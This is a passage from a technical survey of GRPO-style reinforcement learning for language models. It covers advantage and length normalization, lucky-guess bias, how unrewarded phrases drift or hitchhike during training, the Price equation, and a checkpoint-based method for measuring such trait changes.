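In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat the same reweighting as a defect, which they call question-level difficulty bias. They point out that reinforcement-learning programs commonly normalize advantages over a whole batch, which leaves the relative weights of the prompts unchanged. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), drops both the division by the standard deviation and the division by response length. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with it reached 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours on eight GPUs, and its wrong responses stopped getting longer. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, we can't tell from this result how much removing the standard deviation contributed. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the change as accepting noisier gradients in exchange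 for less bias.

DeepSeek later dropped the division by the standard deviation but kept the division by length in the version of GRPO used for DeepSeek-V3.2, according to a comparison of objectives in *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Divides by the group's standard deviation | Length divisor |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, as used for R1 | yes | each response's own length |
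| GRPO, as used for DeepSeek-V3.2 | no | each response's own length |
| DAPO | yes | total length of the group's responses |
| Dr. GRPO | no | a constant |

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, September 2026) raises a different objection, that GRPO can give too much weight to a lucky guess. In a group of 16 with one correct response, that response gets an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 in an evenly split group. "Spurious" here refers to the size of an advantage, which depends on the mix of right and wrong answers in the group. It does not refer to incidental features of the text, such as a restated question or a stock phrase.

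They split a prompt's success rate into a part from reasoning, $p_r$, and a part from guessing:

$$p=p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g.$$

On a four-option question, the probability of guessing correctly, $p_g$, is about 1/4. If the model reasons its way to the answer 10% of the time and guesses otherwise, 69% of its correct responses are guesses. A similar problem occurs with search agents, which can reach the right final answer through redundant or misdirected searches and still receive the full reward.

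The remedy, SignBalance, gives every correct response the same advantage $c$ and every wrong one $-c\,n^+/n^-$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of correct and wrong responses. Contrary to the paper's claim, the magnitude still depends on the group's composition for wrong responses. With seven correct out of eight, the wrong response gets $-7c$. In large groups the average update is $c\,\nabla_\theta p/(1-p)$, so SignBalance shifts weight away from hard prompts and strongly toward easy ones.

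Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 7,500 MATH problems and tested it on eight benchmarks, four with open answers and four with answers drawn from a small set. The averages below come from the published scores.

| Method | Open answers | Small answer sets |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 30.0% | 38.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 29.9% | 38.6% |
| DAPO | 29.7% | 42.8% |
| SignBalance | 30.1% | 43.1% |

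SignBalance beat GRPO where guessing is easy and matched it elsewhere, except on the MATH-500 benchmark, where it scored 53.6% against GRPO's 56.6%. The results for DAPO and Dr. GRPO make guessing an unlikely explanation for the gains. DAPO, whose advantage magnitudes still depend on the group's mix of correct and incorrect answers, did almost as well as SignBalance on small answer sets. Dr. GRPO drops the division by the group's spread and did no better than GRPO. Some of the tests are also very small. The SAT-Math scores are consistent with a test of 64 questions, on which the gain from 65.6% to 71.9% would be four questions.

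Random guessing would rarely have worked on the training data either. The paper's hit rates imply that a random guess of the right type would be correct about 1.5% of the time overall. The paper classifies 56% of the MATH problems as bounded, but that includes problems whose answers are integers from −100 to 100. A random choice among the ten most common answers would be correct only about 2% of the time. The paper states that this strategy would score 20.6%, but that is the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten.

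With a 3-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 43.8% and GRPO 42.8%. For search agents built on a 7-billion-parameter model, SignBalance averaged 37.8% over six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 36.0% for Search-R1 and 36.4% for StepSearch, the best of the six earlier methods. In an ablation on the small model, giving every correct response $+c$ and every wrong one $-c$ averaged 35.1%, and adding the balancing step, which rescales the wrong ones, raised this to 36.6%.

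A more basic reason to doubt the mechanism is that lucky guesses do not, on average, make guessing more common. Suppose the model reasons with probability $m$ and succeeds at rate $r$ when it does, and otherwise guesses among four options. Its success rate is $mr+(1-m)/4$, which increases with $m$ whenever $r$ is above 1/4. As the previous section showed, GRPO's average update on a prompt follows the gradient of that success rate, with or without the division. Guessing therefore becomes more common only on prompts where reasoning does worse than chance, perhaps because the model runs out of tokens or the question is misleading. Such prompts tend to have low success rates, so the division does give more weight to these updates that favor guessing.

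### Dividing by response length

GRPO averages over the tokens of each response before it averages over responses, so the multiplier on each token's score function is $A_i/T_i$, where $T_i$ is the response's length. Each token in a correct response of 200 tokens therefore gets ten times the weight of a token in a correct response of 2,000. Liu and colleagues point out that this favors short correct responses and long wrong ones, since a long wrong response takes a smaller penalty per token. The effect could explain some of the growth in response length that people have taken as a sign of deeper reasoning. Liu and colleagues also found the same division in several open-source PPO programs, although PPO's published formula does not contain it. They suspect that it carried over from pretraining code, where it is harmless because every sequence has the same length.

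Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, shows what this does to the baseline. The proof that a baseline adds no bias relies on the score function averaging to zero. The score function divided by length has no such property, because its average is the gradient of the expected inverse length. With a baseline $b$, the average update is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{T}(R-b)\,s\Big]=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{R}{T}\Big]-b\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac1T\Big],$$

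with $b$ held fixed. The first term rewards short correct responses. The second pushes toward longer responses of every kind, and pushes harder when the baseline is higher. The choice of baseline now affects where training goes as well as how noisy it is.

A biased direction can still lead uphill. Schwab proves that if all correct responses share one length and all wrong ones share another, the length-weighted update still raises the success rate. Trouble requires different lengths among the correct responses or among the wrong ones. In the paper's example, a policy has three possible outcomes:

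| Outcome | Probability | Length | Average push on its logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10% | 100 | −0.0019 |
| Correct, short | 10% | 1 | +0.0090 |
| Correct, long | 80% | 100 | −0.0071 |

The short success gains so much that it takes probability from the long one. The logit of the wrong outcome also falls, but by less than the logit of the long success, and the failure rate rises. This reversal requires an extreme spread of lengths, with the short success at least 33 times shorter than the other two outcomes. In a separate simulation of a branching process, length-weighted training first lost reward, then recovered and overtook the unweighted version.

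Without the division by length, a response's contribution to the update is a sum over its tokens, so long responses move the policy more. In July 2026 Ding and colleagues proved that no length weighting can be both unbiased and length-invariant. Roughly, an unbiased update must give every response the same weight, but equalizing the influence of short and long responses requires a weight proportional to $1/T$. The two agree only if all responses have the same length. Schwab notes that the analysis of these trade-offs rests on explicit assumptions about which policies the model can represent.

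The conflict is specific to policy gradients. For methods that instead fit the policy to a target by regression, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that positive length weights leave the target unchanged, because a policy that fits every response perfectly has zero loss whatever the weights. The weights matter only when the model can't fit every response. Dividing by length then means that an error on a 100-token response adds ten times as much to the loss as an equal error on a 1,000-token response.

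Dividing by response length causes the most trouble when lengths vary widely within a group. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that training was unstable with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose responses to a single prompt differed greatly in length and whose wrong responses grew much longer than its correct ones. Training was stable with a model distilled from R1, whose lengths were more uniform. *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026) reports a drift toward shorter outputs in a vision model that lists the objects in an image. Early in training, short lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage, so dividing by length led the model to list fewer objects. The developers switched to Dr. GRPO's constant divisor.

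*Cliff* (2026) argues that GRPO has no built-in length bias and lengthens responses only when correct ones are longer than wrong ones. Its measure sums the advantage over every token without dividing by length, so the argument fits Dr. GRPO better than the original GRPO. Within that scope the argument is sound, because every token before the last is a decision not to stop, and longer correct responses contain more such decisions to reinforce.

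### Openings that all responses share

Eight responses to one prompt often begin with the same words. Fontana and colleagues examine what happens to those words. Each response applies its own multiplier to the same score function, so the total push on a shared token is proportional to the sum of the multipliers. Group-relative advantages sum to zero, and with equal weights the pushes cancel. Length weights break the cancellation. If the three correct responses in the running example had 200 tokens each and the five wrong ones 400, the sum would be

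$$3\cdot\frac{0.625}{200}-5\cdot\frac{0.375}{400}=+0.0047,$$

and the update would strengthen the shared opening, whatever it said.

This effect is noise when the opening is neutral, though Fontana and colleagues call it a structural bias. Suppose the model opens this way 90% of the time, and the opening affects neither the length nor the correctness of what follows. All eight responses then share the opening in 43% of groups, and those groups tend to strengthen it. In the other groups, the responses that open differently have much larger score functions at that token, and the updates average to zero over all groups. An opening becomes systematically more likely only if it changes what follows, for instance by leading to shorter correct answers.

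This noise resembles the noise from a badly placed baseline. In this example, the pushes would cancel if the baseline were the average reward weighted by inverse length, which is 0.55. The group mean of 0.375 is lower, so when wrong responses are longer, GRPO tends to reinforce whatever the model just did. Chung and colleagues found that low baselines make a policy commit early, and length weighting may have a similar effect here. Switching to the weighted average also has a drawback. Schwab shows that the update then follows the gradient of a success rate in which short responses count more.

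### What AdamW cancels and what it does not

Nearly all of these runs use the optimizer AdamW, which divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of that weight's typical gradient size. Doubling every reward doubles both the gradient and the estimate, so the step stays the same. Fontana and colleagues prove that any uniform rescaling of the rewards cancels like this. AdamW therefore mostly removes the general increase in update size from dividing by $\sigma$. The division still changes how much each prompt counts relative to the others, because AdamW rescales only the sum of the prompts' gradients.

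The cancellation holds only if the objective has no penalty for moving away from a reference model, since scaling the reward would change its weight relative to the penalty. The small constant that AdamW adds to its denominator must also be negligible. PyTorch's default is $10^{-8}$, but some reinforcement-learning programs use $10^{-5}$, which can be comparable to small gradients, and papers often don't report the value.

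AdamW also weakens clipping because it updates the weights using a running average of recent gradients. When a run takes several steps on one batch, the policy keeps moving even after clipping has set the current gradient to zero. Fontana and colleagues suggest that dropping the clip may be worth trying, because GRPO-style methods also converge with a single step per batch, where clipping has no effect.

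### Choosing the divisors

Subtracting the group mean and dividing by a constant length, as Dr. GRPO does, directly optimizes the average success rate. Dividing by a batch-wide standard deviation can keep the scale of the advantages steady without weighting any prompt much more than the others.

When prompts vary widely in difficulty, dividing by the per-prompt standard deviation is reasonable if progress on hard prompts justifies somewhat worse results elsewhere. Results on GSM8K support this choice while many prompts are still unsolved. With groups of eight, the division gives hard prompts only modest extra weight, and it also gives extra weight to nearly solved prompts. F-GRPO, one of the formulas that Decugis and colleagues compare, multiplies the advantage by a power of the failure rate, which keeps most of the boost for hard prompts and reduces it for easy ones. Once the model has solved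 most of the training set, choosing prompts with mixed results matters more than the divisor.

When answers can be guessed, dividing by the standard deviation can give a rare lucky answer an advantage of 2.65 or more. Without the division, the answer still gets 0.875. Asking for a free-form answer instead of a choice among four options makes lucky guesses less likely. SignBalance is worth trying on multiple-choice or search tasks, along with a check on hard open-answer problems, where it could hurt performance the most.

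When responses get longer during training, the developer should plot the lengths of correct and wrong responses separately. If the wrong ones are growing, the per-response divisor is the first thing to check, and a constant can replace it. If the correct ones are growing under a constant divisor, longer responses may succeed more often, and shortening them requires changing the reward. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* proposes scaling the reward according to length instead of subtracting a fixed penalty. A developer who wants to keep the per-response divisor can use Schwab's unbiased estimate to check whether the length-weighted update raises the success rate. The estimate needs at least three independent responses from the current policy, and each product in it must combine different responses. In the three-outcome example, a naive version that reuses the same responses within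 a product has the wrong sign on average for every batch size from 2 to 49.

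## Working out which unrewarded choices will still gain

A small example shows which habits the average update favors. Suppose the model answers the divisor question either by factoring 360, which leads to the right answer 90% of the time, or by listing the divisors one by one, which works 10% of the time. It picks each method half the time, so its success rate is 50%. Half of its responses also contain the phrase "Let's be careful", which the grader ignores. Whether training makes the phrase more common depends on how the model comes to write it.

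### A phrase with no link to the method

Suppose first that the model decides on the phrase independently of the method, using a separate logit. The phrase then behaves like the restated question in the earlier example. The average update to its logit is zero, and single updates move it only by chance. With a success rate of 50%, a baseline of 0.5 halves the variance of these updates.

The rest comes from coincidences within the group. Among groups of eight in which exactly four responses are correct and four contain the phrase, only 51% have the phrase split evenly between correct and wrong responses. In the others, the update pushes the phrase's probability up or down, and no baseline removes this effect.

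These pushes are random in direction, but they add up because nothing pulls the phrase back to 50%. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and each update uses one group of eight with a leave-one-out baseline. Factoring then takes about 170 updates to go from 50% to 90% of responses. Meanwhile, the phrase typically drifts up or down by 2.7 percentage points. Without a baseline it would drift by about 4.8 points, and with groups of 64 by about 0.9. A learning rate of 1 would shorten the run to 17 updates but increase the drift to 8.5 points. A long response contains many such choices, and among a thousand independent ones, the largest rise would be close to 9 points at the lower learning rate. A search for phrases that became more common in training will therefore find some that rose by chance.

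Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, compare this noise to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in a finite population. They put the size of the noise at roughly $1/\sqrt G$ for groups of $G$ responses. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, extend the comparison with a model in which GRPO is neutral between equally correct responses, so noise from small batches can eventually leave only one of them.

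Both papers use a noise formula from population genetics, in which the variance of each change in a frequency $x$ is proportional to $x(1-x)$. An ordinary gradient step on a logit instead gives a variance proportional to $x^3(1-x)^3$, because the noise in the logit has variance proportional to $x(1-x)$ and the frequency changes by $x(1-x)$ times the change in the logit. When a phrase falls from 50% to 1%, the variance shrinks 25-fold under the genetic formula and about 16,000-fold under the logit formula. A phrase with its own logit would therefore tend to stay at a low frequency for a long time instead of disappearing.

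### A phrase that follows the method

Now suppose the model chooses its method first and then writes the phrase 80% of the time after factoring and 20% of the time after listing. The phrase still appears in half of all responses, but it now accompanies success. Responses with it are correct

$$\frac{0.4\times0.9+0.1\times0.1}{0.5}=74\%$$

of the time, and responses without it 26% of the time.

The phrase does nothing to bring this about. Once the model has factored 360, its chance of success is 90% whether or not it writes the phrase, so the phrase's true advantage is zero. The average push on its tokens is also zero, although this is less obvious, because the average multiplier on those tokens is $0.74-0.5=+0.24$. After factoring, the average multiplier is $0.9-0.5=+0.4$ with or without the phrase. Writing the phrase has a score of $+0.2$ there and omitting it has a score of $-0.8$, so the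 average push is

$$0.8\times0.4\times0.2-0.2\times0.4\times0.8=0.$$

The responses that factor and omit the phrase are rarer, but each one pushes against the phrase four times as hard.

The phrase nevertheless becomes more common, because the method it follows does. If $m$ is the share of responses that factor, the phrase's frequency is

$$0.8\,m+0.2\,(1-m)=0.2+0.6\,m.$$

As $m$ rises from 50% to 90%, the phrase's frequency rises from 50% to 74%. It can't exceed 80%, the rate at which the phrase follows factoring, unless something else changes that rate. A perfect critic would give the phrase's tokens zero credit in every response, but it would not slow this rise.

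### A phrase that comes before the method

If the order is reversed, the model first decides whether to write the phrase, which it does half the time. It then uses factoring in 80% of responses that contain the phrase and 20% of those that don't. A large sample of responses would show the same counts as before, with a success rate of 74% with the phrase and 26% without it. But the phrase now affects the choice of method. Writing it raises the expected reward from 0.5 to 0.74, so its true advantage is $+0.24$.

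Every unbiased estimator will, on average, reinforce this phrase, which is correct given how the model currently behaves. The grader doesn't score the phrase itself, but the phrase affects the reward by changing what the model does next. The average gradient on the phrase's logit is $0.5\times0.5\times(0.74-0.26)=+0.12$.

The phrase's advantage is temporary, because training also teaches the model to factor without it. If the model came to factor 90% of the time with or without the phrase, the advantage would be zero. By then the phrase may already be common, and nothing in the reward would make it less so. With exact gradient steps and separate logits for the phrase and for the method in each context, the phrase's frequency reaches about 90% by the time the model factors 90% of the time. Unlike the phrase that follows the method, this one is not capped at 80%.

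### A phrase that shares a parameter with the method

The examples so far gave each choice its own logit, but a neural network uses the same weights for many choices. In the extreme case, one number $u$ is the logit for both factoring and writing the phrase. Given $u$, the model makes the two choices independently, so in any large sample from the current policy, the phrase is uncorrelated with the method and with the reward, as in the first example.

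The average push on $u$ is $+0.2$, all of it from the choice of method, because the phrase's own tokens contribute only noise. But raising $u$ makes both factoring and the phrase more likely, so the phrase reaches 90% when factoring does. If the phrase's logit were $u/2$ instead, the phrase would reach 75%, and with a logit of $-u$ it would fall to 10%.

In a real network the sharing is partial. Let $\mu$ be the gradient of the method's logit with respect to all the weights, and $\varphi$ the gradient of the phrase's logit. The average update is $0.2\,\eta\,\mu$ for learning rate $\eta$. It changes the phrase's logit by $0.2\,\eta\,(\varphi\cdot\mu)$, so that logit rises if the two gradients point in similar directions. The same formula applies when the two choices belong to different prompts, so a phrase can become more common on problems where it never accompanied success.

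Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured this kind of overlap between whole responses. When the update reinforces response $j$ with advantage $A_j$, the log-probability of response $i$ changes by approximately

$$\eta\,A_j\,(s_i\cdot s_j).$$

In one experiment, a second model sorted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's correct solutions to MATH-500 problems by solution method. Pairs that used the same method had much larger positive products $s_i\cdot s_j$ than pairs that used different methods, whose products were weak or negative. Reinforcing one factoring solution therefore also makes other factoring solutions more likely. The experiment did not test incidental phrases.

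Mishra and colleagues found that gradients from different responses overlap heavily. In the layers they tracked in a 4-billion-parameter model, a group's gradients occupied about two effective dimensions, whether the group had two, four or eight responses. Unequal advantages may partly explain this, since a group with one success has one dominant gradient. Still, updates confined to so few directions will probably change many traits at once.

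### Popular responses and equally good rivals

The policy's structure can favor one of several equally good options even without shared parameters. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that any policy that puts all its probability on correct responses maximizes the objective, however it divides that probability among them. The gradient is therefore zero at every such policy. Which correct responses become common depends on the path training takes.

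Two groups of theorists disagree about that route. Rad and colleagues, and the research group Geodesic, model the policy as a table with a separate logit for each response. A gradient step raises each logit in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage. For two equally good responses with advantage $A$ and probabilities $p_i>p_j$, the log-ratio of their probabilities grows at the rate

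$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=\eta\,A\,(p_i-p_j).$$

The more common response gets reinforced more often and eventually dominates, even without noise. Geodesic also simulated runs that began with the two responses equally likely. Early chance differences determined which one came to dominate, and outcomes varied less with larger batches and a lower learning rate. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, by contrast, conclude that GRPO keeps the ratio between the two responses constant on average.

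The disagreement comes from the update rule. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar analyze a natural-gradient flow, which divides out each response's probability and so cancels the head start. The table model uses ordinary gradient steps, as language-model training does, but it treats each response as a single action, whereas a language model builds responses from smaller choices. In the phrase example, suppose the model factors 70% of the time and independently writes the phrase 60% of the time. If each of the four combinations of method and phrase has its own logit, the phrase gains frequency about 9% as fast as factoring does, because it is already popular. If the phrase has a separate logit, it gains nothing. Geodesic cautions that its results depend on how the policy is parameterized and do not prove that language models behave this way.

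*Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) states a stronger theorem for the table model: unless training penalizes moving away from the initial policy, REINFORCE and GRPO settle on just one of several equally good responses with probability 1. The proof has a gap. Let $u$ be the leading response's gain in log-odds over a rival during one update. The proof shows that the average of $e^{u}$ exceeds 1 by some margin, then uses the reciprocal of that average as an upper bound on the average of $e^{-u}$, but it is a lower bound. The conclusion is still plausible for GRPO while wrong responses remain, because of the head-start effect. It fails for REINFORCE without a baseline when the only two responses are both correct, because their log-odds then follow a fair random walk that keeps crossing zero. The paper also shows that if REINFORCE with the penalty converges, the good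 responses keep their initial relative proportions.

### Why a baseline leaves these gains in place

Write $\bar z(\theta)$ for the phrase's frequency under weights $\theta$. One update moves the weights by $\eta\,\hat g$, so for small steps the average change in frequency is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta\bar z]\approx\eta\,\nabla_\theta\bar z\cdot\mathbb{E}[\hat g]=\eta\,\nabla_\theta\bar z\cdot\nabla_\theta J.$$

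The baseline doesn't affect the average of $\hat g$, so it drops out. This leaves the overlap between the direction that makes the phrase more common and the direction that raises the success rate. The table gives the results for the four versions of the example.

| How the model comes to write the phrase | Covariance of phrase and reward | Average push from the phrase's own tokens | First change in frequency, divided by $\eta$ | Frequency once it factors 90% of the time |
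|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% on average |
| After the method | 0.12 | 0 | 0.03 | 74% |
| Before the method | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.03 | about 90% |
| Shared parameter | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 90% |

Counting how often the phrase, the method and success occur together doesn't show whether the phrase is independent of the method or shares a parameter with it, or whether the phrase comes before or after the method. Predicting how much a phrase's probability will rise requires knowing where the phrase appears in the response and how its probability depends on the weights.

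At any given weights, every valid baseline gives the same first-order gain to the phrase. The baseline affects terms proportional to $\eta^2$, which depend on the noise in $\hat g$. It can also influence which weights a run reaches, as Chung and colleagues found, and therefore the gradients later in the run.

### What group centering does cancel

When all eight responses in a group start with the same words and have equal weights, subtracting the group mean makes the pushes on that opening cancel, as the previous section showed. With raw rewards and four correct responses, the opening would get a push of half its score function, regardless of its wording. A fixed baseline of 0.5 would cancel the push in that group but not in a group with five correct responses. The group mean cancels it for any number of correct responses, and so does the leave-one-out baseline, which multiplies all the mean-centered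 rewards by the same factor.

This cancellation removes only noise. Even with raw rewards, an opening that has no effect on success gets an average push of zero, but that average is made up of small pushes up and occasional large pushes down, which group centering removes. A phrase that appears in only some of the responses can still gain, and a shared opening can still change through weights it shares with other choices.

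### Does GRPO reinforce filler?

The common complaint that GRPO reinforces filler as much as reasoning rests on the uniform-credit theorem of Mishra and colleagues. With an outcome reward and no discounting, every token in response $i$ gets the same advantage, $R_i-\bar R$. The theorem is correct, but it is about the multiplier in one sampled response. Training depends on the average of the multiplier times the score function. To find that average for token $t$, let $V$ be the expected reward before the token and $Q$ the expected reward after it. Averaging over everything that follows the token replaces $R$ with $Q$. Replacing the baseline with $V$ changes nothing, because both depend only on information that the choice of token doesn't affect. Therefore

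$$\mathbb{E}[(R-b)\,s_t]=\mathbb{E}[(Q-V)\,s_t].$$

Every token in a response has the same multiplier, but on average each token's update is weighted by its true advantage. Using the group mean instead of a leave-one-out baseline multiplies the expected update by $(G-1)/G$.

The claim that GRPO reinforces filler is false on average for the independent phrase, because $Q=V$. It is also false for the tokens of a phrase that follows the method, although that phrase becomes more common for another reason. The claim is true for a phrase that leads the model to a better method, and the phrase deserves the credit because it raises the expected reward under the current policy.

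*Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (He, Xia and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general version. If each token has an unobservable true reward and the response's score is the sum of these rewards, then the score alone gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient that the token rewards would give. The title goes further than the theorem, which shows that the estimate is correct on average but does not limit how noisy it is. With thousands of tokens per response, it can still need a great many samples.

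Mishra and colleagues argue that GRPO becomes biased when a task has several stages, because it subtracts the value of the starting point instead of the value of the current stage. For stage $h$, which begins in state $s_h$, they give the error as

$$\sum_{h'<h} r_{h'}+V(s_h)-V(s_0),$$

the rewards already received plus the change in value since the start. This is indeed an error in the advantage estimate. But every term depends only on what happened before the current action, so the whole expression acts like a baseline and averages to zero in the gradient. The phrase that follows factoring shows the same error on a small scale. Its tokens carry an average multiplier of $+0.4$ because success is already likely when the model writes them, and the average push is still zero. GRPO's problem with long tasks is therefore the extra variance, and no bias in the gradient follows from this argument.

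*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes uniform credit in a way that comes closer to separating the two effects. It supposes that the advantage of a response is a sum of hidden contributions $a_1,\dots,a_T$ from its tokens, and splits the update for token $t$ into

$$a_t\,s_t+\Big(\sum_{\tau\neq t}a_\tau\Big)s_t.$$

The paper calls the second term noise. Contributions from earlier tokens are noise because they are already fixed when the model chooses token $t$. Contributions from later tokens are noise only if their average doesn't depend on that choice. This holds if $a_t$ is the token's true advantage. If $a_t$ is the token's direct contribution to solving the problem, it fails for the phrase before the method, which contributes nothing directly and gets all of its advantage from the better method that follows.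 The paper defines only the sum of the contributions, so either reading is possible. Under the direct-contribution reading, an algorithm that removed the second term would also remove the credit for useful preparation.

### The Price equation

The examples so far used small steps and simple policies, but an exact formula covers updates of any size. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derive it for language models in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* and identify it as the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait.

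Let $\pi$ be the policy before an update and $\pi'$ the policy after it. Let $z(x,y)$ be the value of some trait for response $y$ to prompt $x$, such as 1 if the response contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. Define the ratio

$$w(x,y)=\frac{\pi'(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)},$$

which is above 1 for responses that became more likely. Multiplying by $w$ turns an average under the old policy into an average under the new one, and the average of $w$ itself is 1, because the new probabilities sum to 1. This requires that every response the new policy can produce was already possible under the old one, which is true of a model that gives every token some probability.

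Let the way of measuring the trait change as well, from $z$ to $z'=z+\Delta z$. With all averages taken under the old policy, the change in the trait's average level is

$$\Delta\bar z=\mathbb{E}[w\,z']-\mathbb{E}[z]=\mathbb{E}[w\,z]-\mathbb{E}[w]\,\mathbb{E}[z]+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z],$$

where the middle step uses $\mathbb{E}[w]=1$. The first two terms form a covariance, so

$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta z].$$

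The covariance is the selection term, and the remainder is the transmission term. Whether a given text contains a phrase doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it, so for a trait of the text $\Delta z=0$ and only the selection term is left. The transmission term matters for traits inside the model, such as the strength of an activation, because an update can change the activation that a given text produces.

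The phrase that follows the method is a quick check. When factoring goes from 50% to 90%, $w$ is 1.8 for responses that factor and 0.2 for those that list. The phrase appears in 40% of responses together with factoring and in 10% together with listing, so

$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)=0.4\times1.8+0.1\times0.2-0.5=0.24,$$

which is the rise from 50% to 74%.

A trait's correlation with success doesn't reliably predict whether it will spread, because the reward can't always stand in for $w$. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, explains that $w$ measures how much each frequency changed, for whatever reason, and equals relative performance only if performance is the only force at work. In the shared-parameter example, the phrase's covariance with the reward is zero. But $w$ is 3.24 for responses that both factor and contain the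 phrase, 0.36 for those that do only one, and 0.04 for those that do neither. The phrase's covariance with $w$ is therefore 0.4, which matches its rise from 50% to 90%.

Replacing $w$ with the reward is a reasonable approximation for one update rule. Rad and colleagues describe a rule that multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\eta A}$ and then rescales, which for small steps gives $w\approx1+\eta A$ and

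$$\Delta\bar z\approx\eta\operatorname{Cov}(A,z).$$

For an ordinary gradient step, $w$ is instead about $1+\eta\,s\cdot\nabla_\theta J$, where $s$ is the response's score function. Substituting this into the covariance gives back $\eta\,\nabla_\theta\bar z\cdot\nabla_\theta J$, the formula used to show why baselines don't matter. Huang and colleagues measured the overlaps between score functions, which affect $w$ through the product $s\cdot\nabla_\theta J$.

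With many prompts, a correlation between trait and reward can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose the model writes the phrase on 80% of its responses to an easy prompt, which it solves 90% of the time, and on 20% of its responses to a hard prompt, which it solves 10% of the time. On each prompt, the phrase has no connection with success. Pooling the responses again gives a success rate of 74% with the phrase and 26% without it. But training can't make the easy prompt come up more often. The average of $w$ is 1 on each prompt separately, so the covariance over all responses is just the average of the covariances within prompts:

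$$\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}(w,z\mid x)\big].$$

If each choice has its own parameters, that average is zero here apart from noise, and the phrase stays at 50%. A comparison that ignores the prompt would wrongly predict a rise.

Soubki and colleagues call a trait a hitchhiker if the reward doesn't target it but its frequency changes because training shifts probability among responses. They illustrate this with a table of 512 prompts and 16 responses to each. A hidden quality determines how likely each response is to earn a reward, and a trait correlates with that quality but does not affect the reward. Over 2,000 GRPO updates, traits with a positive correlation became more common and traits with a negative one became rarer, although the reward function was identical in every run. The Price equation reproduced the curves, which is guaranteed when every probability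 is known, so the informative result is the direction each trait moved.

Under their broad formal criterion, any unrewarded phrase that becomes more or less common over a run counts as a hitchhiker, because the covariances for a trait of the text add up to its entire change in frequency. That includes phrases that drifted by luck and phrases that rose because they led to better methods. The Price equation also needs the probabilities after the update, so on its own it accounts for past changes but doesn't forecast the next one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a decomposition that also measures which training pressures make a trait more common.

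## Measuring whether an unrewarded trait rises with reward

The Price equation averages over every response a model might write. There are too many to list, but a developer who saves checkpoints can estimate the covariance from a sample. Soubki and colleagues did this in three settings: a small table of probabilities, arithmetic questions with hints, and features inside a language model.

### The procedure

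1. Define the trait as a score $z(x,y)$ that a program can compute for any prompt and response, such as 1 if the response contains a phrase and 0 if it does not. Choose several control traits, which should have no connection with success, before training starts.
2. Set aside a fixed collection of prompts that the training run never uses.
3. Save the model before training and after every update.
4. Sample $N$ responses to the held-out prompts from checkpoint $t$. Score each one, and record the log-probability that checkpoint $t$ gave to the whole response, including the marker that ends it.
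5. Run the same responses through checkpoint $t+1$, without generating anything new, and compute each response's probability ratio:
$$w_i=\exp\big(\log\pi_{t+1}(y_i\mid x_i)-\log\pi_t(y_i\mid x_i)\big).$$
6. Take the covariance of ratio and trait, where bars denote sample averages:
$$\hat C=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,z_i-\bar w\,\bar z.$$
7. Sample fresh responses from both checkpoints, and compare the difference in the trait's average with $\hat C$.

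Suppose half of the sampled responses contain the phrase. If their average ratio is 1.06 and the average for the rest is 0.94, the covariance is $0.25\times0.12=0.03$. The update should therefore have raised the phrase's frequency from 50% to 53%.

The log-probabilities must come from the same distribution as the responses. Many samplers sharpen the model's probabilities with a low temperature or discard unlikely tokens, and a developer who uses one has to adjust the log-probabilities in the same way. Soubki and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and discarded no tokens.

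For a trait of the text, steps 6 and 7 estimate the same number, because the Price equation is an identity. They would agree just as closely if the rewards came from coin flips. Agreement confirms that the code works and that the sample is large enough, but it gives no evidence about why the trait changed.

### Sample size and control traits

If the fresh measurement already gives the change, the covariance may seem redundant. Its advantage is precision when an update is small. With 512 responses from each checkpoint and a trait found in half of them, the fresh comparison has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points, more than most single updates move anything. The covariance uses the same responses for both checkpoints, so its error depends on how much the ratios vary. The usual measure of that is the effective sample size,

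$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $N$ when all the ratios are the same and falls toward 1 when a few responses dominate. At an effective size of 450 out of 512, a typical value in one of the experiments below, the standard error is about 0.8 points.

This advantage shrinks when a developer adds up the covariances over many updates, because their errors accumulate. After about 15 updates, the sum is no more accurate than a fresh comparison of the first checkpoint with the last.

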